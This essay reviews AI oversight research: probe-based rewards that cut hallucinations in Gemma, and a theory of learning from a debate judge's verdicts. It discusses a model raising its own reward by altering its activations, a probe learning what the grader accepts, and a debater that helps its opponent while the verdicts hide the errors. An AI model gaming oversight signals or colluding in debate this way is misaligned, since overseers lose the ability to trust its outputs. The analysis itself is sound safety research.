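The model's activations may already indicate which of its answers are doubtful. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use this in *Features as Rewards* to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a language model makes up. They had the language model Gemma write long answers to questions on subjects such as biology and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, then labelled each factual claim as supported or made up. The researchers fitted probes, small models that read one piece of information from activations, to predict these labels.

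When a probe flags a claim, Gemma must keep, retract or correct it. Other probes score the retraction or correction, and their scores are the reward for reinforcement learning. During training, the probes run on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained can't raise its score just by changing its own activations.

The full system fabricated 58% fewer claims than the original Gemma when it could choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Of those 58 points, 48 came from flagging and correcting claims as it wrote, and only 10 came from the trained model fabricating less initially. The probes cost about 90 times less per scored correction than the grader with web search.

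This method needs hardly any human judgements, but it still depends on labels, and the grader can only label claims that it can check against published information. For unpublished facts, the overseer has to hope that a probe fitted to published ones still works. The probe could instead have learned what the grader would accept, much like the human simulator in the diamond example. Prasad and colleagues reply, in effect, that their probes are too simple to learn much that the model doesn't already represent. This limits what a probe could have learned, but a model may well represent what graders accept.

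A probe gives a score but no claim that people could judge or apply themselves. A readable hypothesis Z could make the probe easier to check, because an overseer can compare the probe's scores with the answers of people who use Z. Cases where the scores and answers disagree are worth investigating, even if neither is reliable enough to trust alone.

### Learning from a judge's verdicts

Most theory about debate assumes that AI systems outperform people because they can compute more. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, think the advantage is more likely to come from facts about the world that models have learned and people haven't. Their example is AlphaFold, which probably predicts protein structures well because it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature, not because it can solve the general mathematical problem,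 which is thought to be intractable. They conclude that theories of oversight have neglected learning and should make it central.

In the debate model, one debater proposes a label for a case and defends it, and the other attacks it. A judge then announces which label the debate supports. The debaters never see the true label, so they have to learn from the verdicts alone. For every case, the true label must have a defense that no reply can defeat.

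Lechner and colleagues show that the usual way of scoring debaters can fail under these conditions. The second debater loses whenever the first has an unbeatable answer, so in the worst case all of the second debater's strategies score equally badly, including one that always helps the first debater. In a small constructed example, this leads to wrong labels in at least a quarter of the rounds on average. The judge still sides with the first debater almost every time, so an overseer who looked only at the verdicts would see nothing wrong. The problem disappears in this example if the second debater loses points only in rounds it could have won.

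Making debaters compete can also lead to mistakes. In another constructed example, two debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake however long they continue, while opposed debaters can be wrong in half of the rounds. These are worst cases that developers may rarely meet, but they undermine the assumption that opposing the debaters is always safer.

The result about mistaken judges is more worrying. Suppose cooperating debaters make at most d mistakes while learning from a perfect judge. If k of the judge's verdicts are wrong, the debaters' mistakes can grow in proportion to d × k. Someone who learns from mostly correct labels can do much better, with an error rate that gradually approaches the share of wrong labels. With d = 20 and one wrong verdict in 1,000, the debaters' error rate could stay around 2%, depending on the constants in the bound.

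Debate therefore needs human judges whose verdicts are almost always right, including verdicts about facts they have never learned. A judge can't decide between two claims about a protein if neither debater can cite anything she has reason to believe. In Christiano's scheme, the debaters can cite Z, and Z's fit to D gives her some reason to believe it. But a false passage in Z could mislead her in the same way in every debate that cites it, and learning by debate is very sensitive to repeated wrong verdicts.
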